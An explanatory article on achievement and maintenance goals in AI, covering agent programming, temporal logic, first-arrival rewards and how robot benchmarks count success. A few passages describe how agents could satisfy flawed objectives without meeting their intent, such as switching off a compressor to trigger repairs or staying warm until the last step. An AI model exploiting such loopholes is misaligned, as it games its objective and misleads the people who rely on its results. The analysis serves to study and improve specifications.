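# Achievement goals and maintenance goals in AI objectives

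## Reaching a state and keeping it

In artificial intelligence and software engineering, a system meets an achievement goal as soon as some condition holds at one moment, and meets a maintenance goal only while the condition keeps holding. Getting a cold store below 5 degrees is an achievement goal, and keeping it below 5 degrees is a maintenance goal. Both goals have the same target condition, the yes-or-no statement "the store is below 5 degrees", which is written p in formulas. They differ only in how long p has to hold.

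The difference between reaching a state and keeping it hardly matters for some conditions, such as a robot having measured a rock, because they stay true once achieved. But a cold store warms up again when someone opens the door, so getting it cold and keeping it cold are different jobs. A transient crossing, in which the target condition holds briefly and then fails, satisfies an achievement goal but violates a maintenance goal.

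*What is an Intelligent System?* (Molina, 2026) defines an agent as an entity that can observe its environment and take actions to achieve its goals. In the cold store, the agent might be a controller that reads a thermometer and switches a compressor on and off. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines a policy as a function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. An episode is one run of a task from its start to its end or time limit, such as one night of cooling. The trace is the step-by-step record of the states the system passes through, such as 9, 7, 4.8, 5.3 and 6 degrees. On that trace, the controller meets the achievement goal at the third step, and nothing later can undo this. A maintenance goal that takes effect at the third step fails at the fourth.

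Many agents learn their policy in training. At each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and training changes the policy to increase the total. The objective is the standard by which the designer judges a trace. It can be a sentence, a logical formula or a rule for assigning reward.

### Where the terms come from

One field that uses both terms is the programming of belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The mental words name parts of a program. Beliefs are the stored statements that the program currently treats as true, desires are its goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to, together with plans for reaching them. Yadav and Sardina (2012) describe the usual loop in *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics*. The agent has a library of plans, each with a condition under which it is reasonable and a result it should bring about. The agent picks a plan that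 fits its current beliefs and serves one of its goals, then executes it. For instance, walking to a place is a reasonable plan for an agent that has the goal of being there and believes that the distance is short.

Such a program needs a rule for when to stop pursuing a goal, and the rule differs between achievement goals and maintenance goals. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) write in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* that an agent adopts an achievement goal to bring about a particular state and drops the goal once that state is reached. With a maintenance goal, the agent tries to keep a state true indefinitely. Molina's examples are a self-driving car's destination, which the car can discard on arrival, and a thermostat's acceptable temperature range, which still applies after the room first gets warm.

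The other home is requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a planned system has to do. In 1993 Dardenne, van Lamsweerde and Fickas published a method called KAOS, in which an analyst labels each goal with a verb. Eight years later van Lamsweerde, in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, summed up the meanings:

- Achieve: the target condition holds at some time in the future.
- Cease: at some time in the future it no longer holds.
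- Maintain: it holds at all times in the future, unless some other stated condition releases the system.
- Avoid: it never holds.

Van Lamsweerde writes that Achieve and Cease goals generate behaviour, while Maintain and Avoid goals restrict it. In train control, for example, Achieve[TrainProgress] is the goal that a train on one block of track eventually reaches the next block, and Maintain[DoorsClosedWhileMoving] is the goal that a train's doors stay closed while it is moving.

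The train case also shows how an achievement goal can depend on a maintenance goal that nobody has written down. An analyst might split TrainProgress into two smaller goals: the signal for the next block eventually turns to "go", and a train with a "go" signal eventually moves on. Neither goal guarantees that the train will still be on its block when the signal changes, and the split fails without that. Van Lamsweerde finds the gap by matching the split against a library of proven patterns, which supplies the missing goal, Maintain[TrainWaiting]: the train stays on its block until it is on the next one.

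The distinction is still in use, sometimes under other names. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, divides the goals of an autonomous system into "transient" ones, such as completing a parking manoeuvre or charging a battery to 80%, and "invariant" ones, such as avoiding collisions. (Unlike in "transient crossing", "transient" here covers any achievement goal, however long its result lasts.) Sifakis wants both in one system because invariant goals prevent bad outcomes without ensuring progress, and transient goals ensure progress without preventing bad outcomes. For example, a car whose only goal was to avoid collisions could meet it by never leaving the garage.

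### Actions or states, one state or many

By 2008 agent programmers were using various types of goals, and van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008) sought to organize them in *Goals in Agent Systems*.

They divide goals twice. Some goals are about actions and others are about states of affairs. Among the goals about states, some refer to a single state and others to many. The cold store can supply an example of each type they place in this scheme:

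| Type of goal | What it refers to | In the cold store |
|---|---|---|
| Perform | actions | run the compressor for twenty minutes |
| Achievement | a single state | be below 5 degrees at some moment |
| Query | a single state, in which the agent has a piece of information | find out whether the store is below 5 degrees |
| Maintenance | many states | stay below 5 degrees |

The perform goal is easy to confuse with the achievement goal. A controller with the perform goal is finished after running the compressor for twenty minutes, even if the door was open throughout and the store is at 9 degrees. With the achievement goal, it is finished when it believes the store is cold, however it got that way.

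The three researchers then develop a general definition from this classification. A goal represents the courses of events that an agent prefers and has chosen to put effort into bringing about. For a computer system, a course of events is a trace, so a goal is a set of traces, and the agent fulfils it if the actual trace is in the set.

A maintenance goal covers many states, but it need not cover all future states. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues allow a maintenance goal to end, so that the agent keeps up one condition until another comes true. They also mention a variant for later work, the repetitive achievement goal, such as reaching a condition every day. If the goal were to bring a store below 5 degrees every day, a one-minute dip each midnight would satisfy it, so this variant is closer to an achievement goal than it may sound.

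### The life of a goal

The same paper describes how an agent handles a goal. The agent adopts the goal, activates it, makes and executes plans for it, may suspend it, and may finally drop it. Every type of goal follows this scheme, but the conditions that trigger each step differ by type.

When "below 5 degrees" is an achievement goal, the controller adopts it, perhaps because an operator typed it in. The goal starts out suspended, which means the controller has it but is not yet working on it. Activating it requires no special condition. Once the goal is active, the controller makes a plan, such as running the compressor at full power, and executes it step by step. If the plan ends and the store is still at 7 degrees, the controller makes another plan. It continues until it believes that either the success condition or a failure condition holds, and then drops the goal. A failure condition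 is one that the programmer has chosen as a sign that success is out of reach, such as a broken compressor. If the store is already below 5 degrees at the start, the controller drops the goal straight after activating it.

As a maintenance goal, "below 5 degrees" stays suspended as long as the agent believes the store is cold. When the agent starts to believe the store is too warm, it activates the goal, makes a plan and cools the store. When the plan has finished and the store is cold, the agent suspends the goal again. The goal has no condition for being dropped unless the designer adds one, such as "until the store is empty".

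So the difference between the two kinds of goal appears after success. Until then the agents may behave identically, and the one with the achievement goal may try just as hard. Once it has succeeded, nothing in its program would respond if the store later warmed up, so somebody would have to give it the goal again.

The agent tests all these conditions against its beliefs, which can be wrong. An error does more harm with the achievement goal, because one faulty reading of 4 degrees is enough for the agent to drop the goal permanently while the store is still warm. An agent with the maintenance goal may also stop cooling too early after a faulty reading, but the next correct reading reactivates the goal.

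Harland and colleagues describe the life cycle slightly differently. They make the waiting period a separate state, called Monitoring, and treat it as the feature that distinguishes maintenance goals from achievement goals. In their scheme, when a maintenance goal is suspended, the agent stops monitoring its condition altogether. They also allow a maintenance goal to have a "success condition", but warn that the phrase is misleading here because it marks when the goal stops being relevant. If the operator empties the cold store for the winter, the controller's goal ends because there is nothing left to keep cold, and the controller has not accomplished it in the way it would accomplish a one-off cooling job.

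### Repairing a breach and preventing one

An agent can maintain a condition reactively, by restoring it after it fails, or proactively, by predicting that it will fail and acting beforehand. Harland and colleagues take their account of maintenance goals from *On proactivity and maintenance goals* (Duff, Harland and Thangarajah, 2006) and apply it to a Mars rover.

Each Martian day the rover leaves its base to explore a region. On this day, its achievement goals are to examine a nearby rock and then drive to a canyon and survey it. It also has a maintenance goal, which is to always keep enough battery charge to return to base. While the charge is sufficient and seems likely to stay that way, the rover only monitors it.

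If the charge drops below what the journey home requires, a reactive rover adopts a recovery goal of getting the charge back above that limit, and pursues it by recharging from the sun. A proactive rover also has a look-ahead mechanism, which might check its current plans for steps that would breach the condition. If the mechanism predicts that the drive to the canyon will leave too little charge, the rover adopts a preventive goal before the charge drops too low, and reduces its activity. It may also suspend or abandon the canyon survey, because Harland and colleagues consider it irrational to keep pursuing an achievement goal that the agent knows will breach a maintenance goal.

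The recovery goal and the preventive goal are both achievement goals. The rover drops each of them on success and goes back to monitoring. If a recovery attempt fails, the rover tries again. In this design, a maintenance goal therefore consists of continuous monitoring plus the achievement goals that the agent creates whenever it finds a problem.

Reactive maintenance is the weaker of the two, and it falls short of the plain meaning of "keep". It ensures only that the condition returns after each failure, without limiting how often the condition fails or for how long. That may be acceptable in a cold store, where ten minutes at 6 degrees probably spoils nothing. It is worse for the rover. If the rover reacts only when its charge no longer covers the way home, it is already stuck until the sun recharges it. Proactive maintenance avoids this only to the extent that its predictions are accurate,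 and Harland and colleagues expect the look-ahead to be less than fully reliable and to cover a limited period.

Prevention is also harder to program. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues call it the ideal, but point out that an agent may have to refrain from actions as well as take them, which requires reasoning that their scheme does not easily represent. The maintenance goal they build is reactive.

### The lasting state and the single moment

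People often have a lasting state in mind when they write down an achievement goal. In *Where do Goals Come from*, Regev and Wegmann (2005) offer a reason for this based on cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. They argue that an organisation survives by keeping many quantities within bounds, such as its revenue, its reputation and its relations with suppliers. They call these stable states norms. When a quantity drifts out of bounds, the organisation takes corrective action. Regev and Wegmann say that an achievement goal typically represents such an action, while a maintenance goal represents the norm behind it. For example, an organisation might set the goal "Bring this year's costs down" because somebody wants its finances to stay sound. They add that many norms are never made explicit and that people often follow them without being aware of it, so they advise analysts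 to look for the norm that each achievement goal is supposed to protect.

Regev and Wegmann's argument is theoretical, and they offer no count of real projects to support it. It also fits some goals badly, such as measuring a rock. But it explains how a specification can include the goal of reaching a state and omit the goal of keeping it, which people still have in mind.

Tools for programming agents have also favored achievement goals. When van Riemsdijk and colleagues surveyed the research on agents, achievement goals had received the most attention. AgentSpeak, a well-known language for BDI agents, has a built-in symbol for achievement goals. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge point out in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* that it has none for goals such as "maintain P until Q becomes true". Programmers each had to build such goals in their own way from ordinary plans until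 Hübner and colleagues published standard patterns.

This mismatch matters more when an agent pursues its objective well. *General agents contain world models* defines the optimal agent as the one whose policy maximises the probability of achieving the goal. Suppose the operator of the cold store wants the food to keep until morning and writes "get the temperature below 5 degrees". One policy cools the store to 4.9 degrees for a minute and switches off. Another holds it at 3 degrees all night. If both are certain to get below 5 degrees once, they are equally good by that definition. If the objective also includes keeping the electricity bill low, the first policy scores better on it.

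## The two goals in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating conditions on traces. Computer scientists use it mainly for systems with no natural end, such as operating systems and the controllers of industrial plants, so an LTL trace is normally infinite. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. Achievement and maintenance goals need only a few formulas:

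- F p, "eventually p": p holds at this step or at some later one.
- G p, "always p": p holds at this step and at every later one.
- GF p, recurrence: at every step, F p is true. However far the trace has run, p still holds now or later, so p holds infinitely often.
- FG p, persistence: at some step, G p becomes true. From then on p holds for good.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that.

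Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write an achievement goal as F p and a maintenance goal as G p. They use p U q for a maintenance goal that lasts a limited time, as in "keep the store below 5 degrees until it is empty". But p U q is false if q never happens, so a store that stays cold forever but is never emptied would violate the goal. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, also use a weaker operator, "unless", which is true in that case too. This operator better matches van Lamsweerde's Maintain goals, which hold unless a stated condition releases the system.

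If a store starts out warm, G p is false at the first step, and later cooling cannot make it true. An engineer can instead evaluate G p from the step at which the maintenance goal takes effect, or use FG p, which allows a delay before the store has to be cold. FG p sets no deadline, so the delay can be any finite length.

### Three traces

In the three traces below, 1 means that the target condition p holds at that step and 0 means that it does not. After the tenth step, p stays false in A, stays true in B, and keeps alternating in C.

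| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ten steps | 0010000000 | 0000011111 | 0101010101 |
| First arrival | step 3 | step 6 | step 2 |
| Steps in the state | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Entries | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Longest stay | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| State at step 10 | out | in | in |
| F p | yes | yes | yes |
| GF p | no | yes | yes |
| FG p | no | yes | no |
| G p | no | no | no |

The rows from first arrival through the state at step 10 describe only the first ten steps, but the formulas refer to the whole infinite traces.

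For any condition p, G p implies FG p, which implies GF p, which implies F p. None of these implications holds in reverse. Trace A shows that F p does not imply GF p, and trace C shows that GF p does not imply FG p.

Someone who wants a cold store would choose B, even though it is the last of the three to get cold. C gets cold first, is cold for the same total time as B, and has five times as many entries into the cold state as either of the others.

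### Reactive maintenance is recurrence

Van Riemsdijk and colleagues express reactive maintenance as G(not p implies F p), which means that at every step, if p does not hold, it will hold later. The formula is equivalent to GF p, although it looks like a condition on repairs.

To see this, suppose a trace satisfies G(not p implies F p). At any step where p holds, F p is true because "eventually" includes the present. At any step where p does not hold, F p follows from the formula. F p is therefore true at every step, so the trace satisfies GF p. Conversely, if F p is true at every step, it is true at the steps where p fails.

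So trace C satisfies the formula for reactive maintenance. Even a strict time limit on repairs would not exclude it, because each failure lasts a single step. The formula does not restrict how long the store stays cold between failures.

The formula for reactive maintenance also puts no condition on what causes the failures. A programmer who builds reactive maintenance is probably thinking of a cold store that warms up when someone opens the door. But a controller also satisfies the formula if it switches off its own compressor, lets the store warm up, and then cools it again.

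### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Manna and Pnueli sort conditions on infinite traces into classes by looking at prefixes. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some step, which is what an observer has recorded by then. Take a yes-or-no test on prefixes, such as "p holds at the last step". The classes differ in how many prefixes of a trace have to pass:

| Class | Prefixes that pass | Formula for the test "p holds at the last step" |
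|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | at least one | F p |
| Safety | all | G p |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | GF p |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | FG p |

In trace A, only the three-step prefix passes this test. In trace B, every prefix of six or more steps passes, and in trace C, every prefix of even length does.

The classes of recurrence and persistence each contain both guarantee and safety, because the test may depend on the whole prefix. If a trace satisfies F p, every prefix from the first time p holds onwards passes the test "p has held at least once so far". F p is therefore also a persistence condition, but for that test rather than for p, which is why A can satisfy F p but neither GF p nor FG p. An achievement goal for "the store is cold" is the same as a persistence goal for "the store has been cold at some time". Like "the rover has measured a rock", that statement stays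 true once it becomes true, however warm the store later gets.

Combining the basic classes produces larger ones. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) gives "F a and G b" as an example of the obligation class and "GF a and FG b" as an example of the reactivity class.

Manna and Pnueli also use the classes to compare ways of responding to a request. Let r mean that the operator asks for a cold store:

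- r implies F p: if the operator asks at the first step, the store is cold at some time.
- G(r implies F p): after every request, the store is cold at least once.
- G(r implies FG p): after every request, the store eventually becomes cold for good.
- GF r implies GF p: if the requests never cease, neither do the cold moments, but the system may ignore any finite number of requests.

If the operator asks only once, at step 5, trace A violates G(r implies F p) because its only cold moment came before the request. Traces B and C satisfy that formula, but only B satisfies G(r implies FG p).

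Manna and Pnueli recommend the classes as a checklist for people who write specifications. Their example is a program in which two processes must never be in a critical section of code at the same time. A program that never lets either process in meets this requirement. Checking the list would remind the engineer to also require that each process that tries to enter eventually does. An engineer can use the same check on a goal of the form F p to consider whether to add a persistence condition.

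### Safety and liveness

An older and coarser division comes from Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. These descriptions were informal. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave exact definitions:

- A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it.
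- A property is a liveness property if every finite prefix has some continuation that satisfies it.

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the proof, call a prefix hopeless if no continuation of it has the property P. Let S be the set of traces without a hopeless prefix, and let L be the set of traces that are in P or outside S. A trace in both S and L must be in P, and every trace in P is in both. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because a prefix that is not hopeless has a continuation in P, and all continuations of a hopeless prefix are outside S and hence in L.

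Their example of a mixed property is "until". For the cold store, p U q splits into the safety property that the store does not get warm before it is empty, and the liveness property that it is eventually empty.

Maintenance and achievement goals do not correspond exactly to safety and liveness properties. G p is a safety property and F p is a liveness property, but GF p and FG p are liveness properties too, because p could still hold at every step from the eleventh on, whatever happened in the first ten. The division into safety and liveness therefore groups F p, GF p and FG p together, although traces A, B and C differ on exactly these formulas. An engineer who adds "a liveness requirement" to a specification may have added no more than F p. Manna and Pnueli consider it an advantage of their own classes that they separate a good thing that happens once from one that happens infinitely often.

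### When the trace has a last step

Most tasks for AI agents have a last step. De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* examines what the formulas mean in that case. F p and G p keep their meanings, but they cover only the steps up to the end of the trace. GF p and FG p both reduce to "p holds at the last step".

On a finite trace, GF p and FG p are each true exactly when p holds at the last step. GF p requires F p to be true at every step, including the last, where p itself must hold because no later step remains. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, F p is true at every step, so GF p is true. FG p requires p to hold from some step until the end, which includes the last step. Conversely, if p holds at the last step, G p is true there, so FG p is true.

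Over ten steps, neither formula can distinguish B from C, since both traces end with a 1. C passes only because ten is even, and it would fail over nine steps. The trace 0000000001 also passes. The formula for reactive maintenance is equivalent to GF p and reduces in the same way, so an agent that knows when the episode ends could let the store stay warm until the last step.

De Giacomo and Vardi note that the problem affects only direct nesting of "eventually" and "always". Formulas with "and" or "implies" in between can still be informative. One that works for these traces is "F p and G(p implies G p)", which requires the store to get cold and then stay cold until the end. B satisfies it over ten steps, while A and C do not. One brief lapse violates the formula, but it still accepts 0000000001.

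Another approach keeps the trace infinite and uses finite-trace formulas only to test its prefixes. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) introduced two logics that do this. *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) explains that a formula can require the test to pass on some prefix, on all prefixes, on infinitely many, or on all but finitely many. These options correspond to Manna and Pnueli's four basic classes. If the test is "p holds at the last step", they give F p, G p, GF p and FG p, which again distinguishes B from C. The logics can express exactly what LTL can, but they are meant to make computation easier, because finite-trace formulas lead to simpler automata. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates ordinary LTL into one of them.

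### What a finite record can settle

Anyone checking a system that runs forever has only a finite record of its behavior. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, study a version of LTL that gives one of three answers for such a record: "true" if every continuation of the record satisfies the formula, "false" if none does, and a question mark otherwise.

| Formula | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
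|---|---|---|
| F p | yes, once p holds | no |
| G p | no | yes, once p fails |
| GF p | no | no |
| FG p | no | no |
| p U q | yes, once q holds and p has held until then | yes, if p fails before q holds |

In the three traces, the records confirm F p at steps 3, 6 and 2 respectively, and refute G p at step 1. GF p and FG p remain undecided however long the records get, because the stores' behavior could still change. The store in trace A might become permanently cold tomorrow, the store in B might break down, and the store in C might settle.

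Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, therefore classes GF p and FG p as not monitorable, meaning that a program monitoring the system could never determine whether they hold. Amjad and colleagues show the same for G(r implies F a), the requirement that every request eventually gets an acknowledgement. Any finite record could be followed by endless requests without an acknowledgement, which would violate the requirement, or by endless acknowledgements, which would satisfy it. Reactive maintenance has this form, with a failure of p as the request and the return of p as the acknowledgement. So no finite record can show that an agent has failed at reactive maintenance, even if the store has been warm for a year.

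A fixed deadline removes the difficulty. By step 10, the record shows whether "the store is cold at every step from 6 to 10" is true or false. But the condition no longer covers steps after 10.

The difference between confirming and refuting also affects when an agent can receive credit. In *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals*, Yao, Alechina and Logan design BDI agents whose goals are formulas on finite traces, such as "recharge at some point and never let the battery run empty". The agent receives the value of an achievement goal (F) at the first state where the goal becomes true, which may be before the trace ends. It receives the value of a maintenance goal (G) only at the last state, because until then the condition could still fail.

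### Maximum and minimum margins

So far the target condition has been either true or false, but a store at 4.9 degrees only just meets it, while a store at 2 degrees meets it comfortably. Signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for quantities that vary over time, captures this difference by replacing the truth value of p with a margin, here 5 minus the temperature. The score of F p is the maximum margin over time, and the score of G p is the minimum. A positive score means the formula is true, and a negative score means it is false.

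If the temperatures are 9, 7, 4.8, 5.3 and 6 degrees, the margins are −4, −2, 0.2, −0.3 and −1. F p scores 0.2 and G p scores −4.

An agent that maximises one of these scores acquires a preference about fluctuation. Suppose that one policy holds the store at 4 degrees and another makes it swing between 2 and 6 degrees, with an average margin of 1 degree under both. The score for F p is the maximum margin, which is 3 for the swinging store and 1 for the steady one, so it favours the fluctuating policy. The score for G p is the minimum margin, which is −1 for the swinging store and 1 for the steady one, so it favours the steady policy.

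Random fluctuation has the same effect. If the margins at ten steps are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected maximum is about μ + 1.54σ and the expected minimum about μ − 1.54σ. An agent with the F score would therefore accept a store that is 1.5 degrees warmer on average if this raised the standard deviation by one degree. An agent with the G score would accept extra running costs to eliminate the fluctuation.

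Neither score measures duration. A margin of 3 degrees for one step gives the same maximum as 3 degrees all night, and one step at a bad temperature gives the same minimum as a whole night at that temperature. If the store starts warm, with a first reading of 9 degrees, the score for G p can never exceed −4, even if the agent then cools the store. STL allows time bounds on its operators, so a designer can apply G only from step 6 to step 10, or require p to hold for a minimum time (a dwell time).

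Nesting the operators does not help on a finite trace, because the scores for FG p and GF p both equal the margin at the last step. For FG p, each starting point is assigned the worst margin from there to the end, and the score is the highest of these values. Starting later leaves fewer steps, which can never make the worst margin lower, so the last step gives the highest value. For GF p, each starting point is assigned the best margin from there to the end, and the score is the lowest of these values, which also occurs at the last step. In the five-step example, both scores are −1, the margin at 6 degrees.

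### Constraints in a planning language

Automated planners search for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. An ordinary planning goal must hold at the end of the plan. De Giacomo and Vardi encode it as F g, where g is the goal condition, and ask whether some trace satisfies the formula. Both versions give the same answer about whether a plan exists, because a planner can always end the plan at the first step where g holds. A plan for cooling a cold store can therefore end as soon as the store is cold, and the problem does not cover what happens after the last action.

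PDDL3, a version of the Planning Domain Definition Language from the mid-2000s, lets the user put conditions on the whole course of a plan. A user can make such a condition compulsory, or make it a preference that the planner may violate at a penalty. With one state per time step, some of the constraints apply to the ten-step traces as follows:

| Constraint | Meaning | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
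| at end p | p holds in the final state | no | yes | yes |
| sometime p | p holds in at least one state | yes | yes | yes |
| always p | p holds in every state | no | no | no |
| hold-during 6 10 p | p holds from time 6 until time 10 | no | yes | no |
| at-most-once p | p holds during at most one unbroken stay | yes | yes | no |

On a finite trace, "sometime" and "always" are F and G, and GF p and FG p both reduce to "at end". "At-most-once" limits the number of separate periods in which p holds, not their length, so a plan in which the store never gets cold also satisfies it. Together, "at-most-once" and "at end" are equivalent to "F p and G(p implies G p)". Of the constraints that B satisfies, only "hold-during" rules out a store that first gets cold at step 10.

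## Paying on first arrival

The usual way to turn an achievement goal into a reward is to give the agent 1 at the first step where the target condition holds and 0 at every other step. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) defines this rule for a robot that has H steps to complete a task. States in which the task is complete have a reward of 1, and all others have 0. The robot receives the 1 only once, because it then enters a terminal state that gives 0 for the rest of the episode. The total reward for an episode is therefore 1 or 0, and its average over many episodes is the probability that the policy completes the task at least once within H steps. In temporal logic terms, the agent maximises the probability of F p on a finite trace.

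Some programs end the episode on arrival, and others let it continue but give no further reward. The total reward is the same in both cases.

### What the three traces earn

Most learning algorithms also apply a discount factor γ, so that a reward at step t counts γ to the power t−1. If the target condition first holds at step T, the discounted total is

0 + 0 + … + γ^(T−1) × 1 + 0 + 0 + … = γ^(T−1).

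The step of first arrival is the only fact about the trace that appears in this value. For the three traces of the cold store, where A is cold for a single step, B stays cold from step 6 on, and C alternates, the rule gives:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | step 3 | step 6 | step 2 |
| Value with γ = 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Value with γ = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Value with γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

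B is the only trace that keeps the store cold, but it ranks last for every γ between 0 and 1. Without the discount, the traces tie, so the agent still has no reason to prefer B.

With γ = 0.9, a faster but less reliable policy can earn more than a slower, reliable one. A policy that gets the store cold at step 2 in two thirds of episodes, and never in the others, earns 0.60 on average, slightly more than a policy that produces trace B every time.

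*Z-1* (2026) deliberately builds this preference for speed into the training of a robot model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. In the basic version of the training, every successful run scores the same, so the training does not reward finishing sooner. *Z-1* changes this by multiplying the score of a successful run by γ^d, where d is the number of short action sequences ("chunks") before the first completion. If γ were 0.98, a run that finished after 20 chunks would score 0.67, and one that took 40 would score 0.45.

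The developers also expected this to favour short runs at the expense of reliable ones. Their training method compares several runs of the same task, making the policy more like those that score above the group's average and less like those below it. If every run succeeded, training would therefore push the policy away from the slow ones. For such groups, the developers instead measure scores from the slowest success, which makes that run neutral. They keep the average for groups that contain failures, so training can still push the policy away from a slow success. For example, six runs at 0.67, one at 0.45 and one failure at 0 have an average of 0.56, so the run at 0.45 is below average.

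Z-1 raised the average success rate on 24 simulated household tasks by 13.2 percentage points, to 80.6%. The bonus for speed was one of several changes, and the developers used it for only some tasks, so this figure does not isolate its effect.

### After the payment

An agent learns what to do in a state by comparing the rewards that follow its different actions there. Once the agent has received the reward for arriving, every action is followed by a total reward of 0. Holding the store at 3 degrees then earns the same as switching off the compressor, so training favours neither. If the episode stops on arrival, the agent never experiences the states that come afterwards.

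The rule does not reward leaving the target either, so the agent's behaviour after arrival is a by-product of what it learned to do before arrival. A controller that learned to run the compressor whenever the store is warm may well continue to do so and keep the store cold, but a robot arm that learned to move quickly towards a mark may continue past it.

A discount also has a more direct effect. It favors the quickest way to reach a state, which is often a poor way to stay in it. Suppose a robot has to slide a cube a distance d to a mark, and can speed it up or slow it down at a rate of at most a. The fastest way is to accelerate the whole distance, which takes √(2d/a) and sends the cube across the mark at top speed. To stop the cube on the mark, the robot has to brake over the second half of the distance, and the whole movement takes 2√(d/a), about 1.41 times as long. If the crossing takes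 10 steps, the stop takes about 14. With γ = 0.9, the crossing earns 0.39 and the stop earns 0.25.

### Hits by chance

A policy can also collect the reward without any control over the target condition. Suppose noise puts a system in the target condition with probability 0.1, independently at each step. The probability that the system misses it for 50 steps in a row is 0.9^50, or about 0.005, so the system has about a 99.5% chance of reaching it at least once in 50 steps.

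| Steps in the episode | At least one hit | In the target at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 87.8% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 10% |

The longer the time limit, the better the noisy system looks, although it still spends only a tenth of its time in the target.

Discounting does not remove the problem. If the time limit is long, the expected value of the first hit under pure noise is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9γ), or 0.53 for γ = 0.9. A policy that reliably gets the store cold at step 8 and keeps it cold earns 0.48, so the rule ranks it below pure noise.

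Independence is a strong assumption, because the temperature of a real store changes slowly. If only every fifth step were effectively a new draw, 50 steps would amount to ten draws, and the chance of at least one hit would be 65%, still far above 10%.

The same arithmetic applies to errors in measurement. If a program that checks for success wrongly reports it at one step in a thousand, and its errors are independent, it will count about 26% of failed 300-step episodes as successes, compared with 0.1% for a single check at the end. Missed successes do less harm under the first-arrival rule, because if the state lasts, a checker that misses it at one step can still detect it at the next.

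### How robot researchers count success

Researchers in robot manipulation use first arrival to evaluate robots at least as often as they use it to reward them. ManiSkill, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks, records both "success_once", which is true if the robot succeeded at any point in the episode, and "success_at_end", which is true if it was successful at the final step.

ManiSkill's *Setup* guide for learning from demonstrations, in which a robot imitates recorded examples, says success_once is generally "the only metric that matters" and the one researchers typically report. Its *Setup* guide for reinforcement learning lists both measures without ranking them. Both guides tell users not to stop an evaluation episode on success, so researchers who report only the first measure can still compute the second.

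RLinf's *RL with ManiSkill Benchmark*, a guide to software for training robot models, recommends success_once for monitoring training. In *ManiSkill-HAB*, Shukla, Tao and Su (2024) test each policy regularly during training and keep the version with the highest success_once rate. Their reward gives detailed feedback on the robot's movements, but choosing versions this way favours those that reach success, whether or not they maintain it.

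In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) train robots with rewards from a model that watches video of the robot and estimates its progress. In evaluation, they count an episode as successful if the success condition holds at any step. They write that a brief lift of an object counts, and that this is consistent with earlier work. For their real robot, "pick up the can" means that the can visibly leaves the table at some point. One of their tasks is stricter and requires the robot to push a can so that it ends up within 1 cm of a cube.

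Newer benchmarks do much the same. *ManipScope* (2026) records success when its conditions are met during execution. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), which tests how well the language model GPT-6 Astra can control a robot, ends a simulated trial as soon as an automatic evaluator detects success. For trials on the real robot, people apply the same criteria afterwards from video. Only the simulation stops the robot before it can undo a success, which could explain some of the difference between simulated and real success rates.

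### How often robots lose the state again

The clearest numbers come from an older data set. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, recorded robots with three fingers, called TriFingers, that pushed a cube to a target position or lifted it to a target position and orientation in the air. They distinguish three notions of success:

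- Momentary success means that the cube is at the goal at a single time step. Its average over an episode is the fraction of steps spent at the goal.
- Success, without any addition, means that the cube is at the goal at the end of the episode.
- Transient success means that the cube was at the goal at any time in the episode.

Gürtler and colleagues chose success at the end of the episode as their main measure because achieving the goal briefly is much easier than maintaining it. For instance, a robot may push a cube through the goal by accident. The end of the episode is also a single moment, but they argue that a robot is unlikely to be at the goal then unless it has stayed there for a while.

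For lifting on the real robots, their best policy got the cube to the goal at some point in 87% of episodes, and the cube was there at the end in 66%. In 21% of episodes, about a quarter of those in which the cube reached the goal, it was no longer there at the end. The cube was at the goal for 52% of all time steps, which include the time needed to grasp and lift it.

The robots often dropped the cube. Gürtler and colleagues blame vibrating fingers, unstable grasps, and noisy estimates of the cube's position that made the robots shake. They trained a second policy with smoothed movements, and it dropped the cube less often. Its transient success was lower, at 82%, and its success at the end was slightly lower, at 64%. But its total reward, which depended on the cube's distance from the goal at every step, was 13% higher, an improvement that transient success alone would not have shown.

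The training reward depended on closeness to the goal throughout the episode, so first-arrival reward did not cause these losses. The policy had a reason to hold on to the cube, and success_once would still have hidden the 21-point loss.

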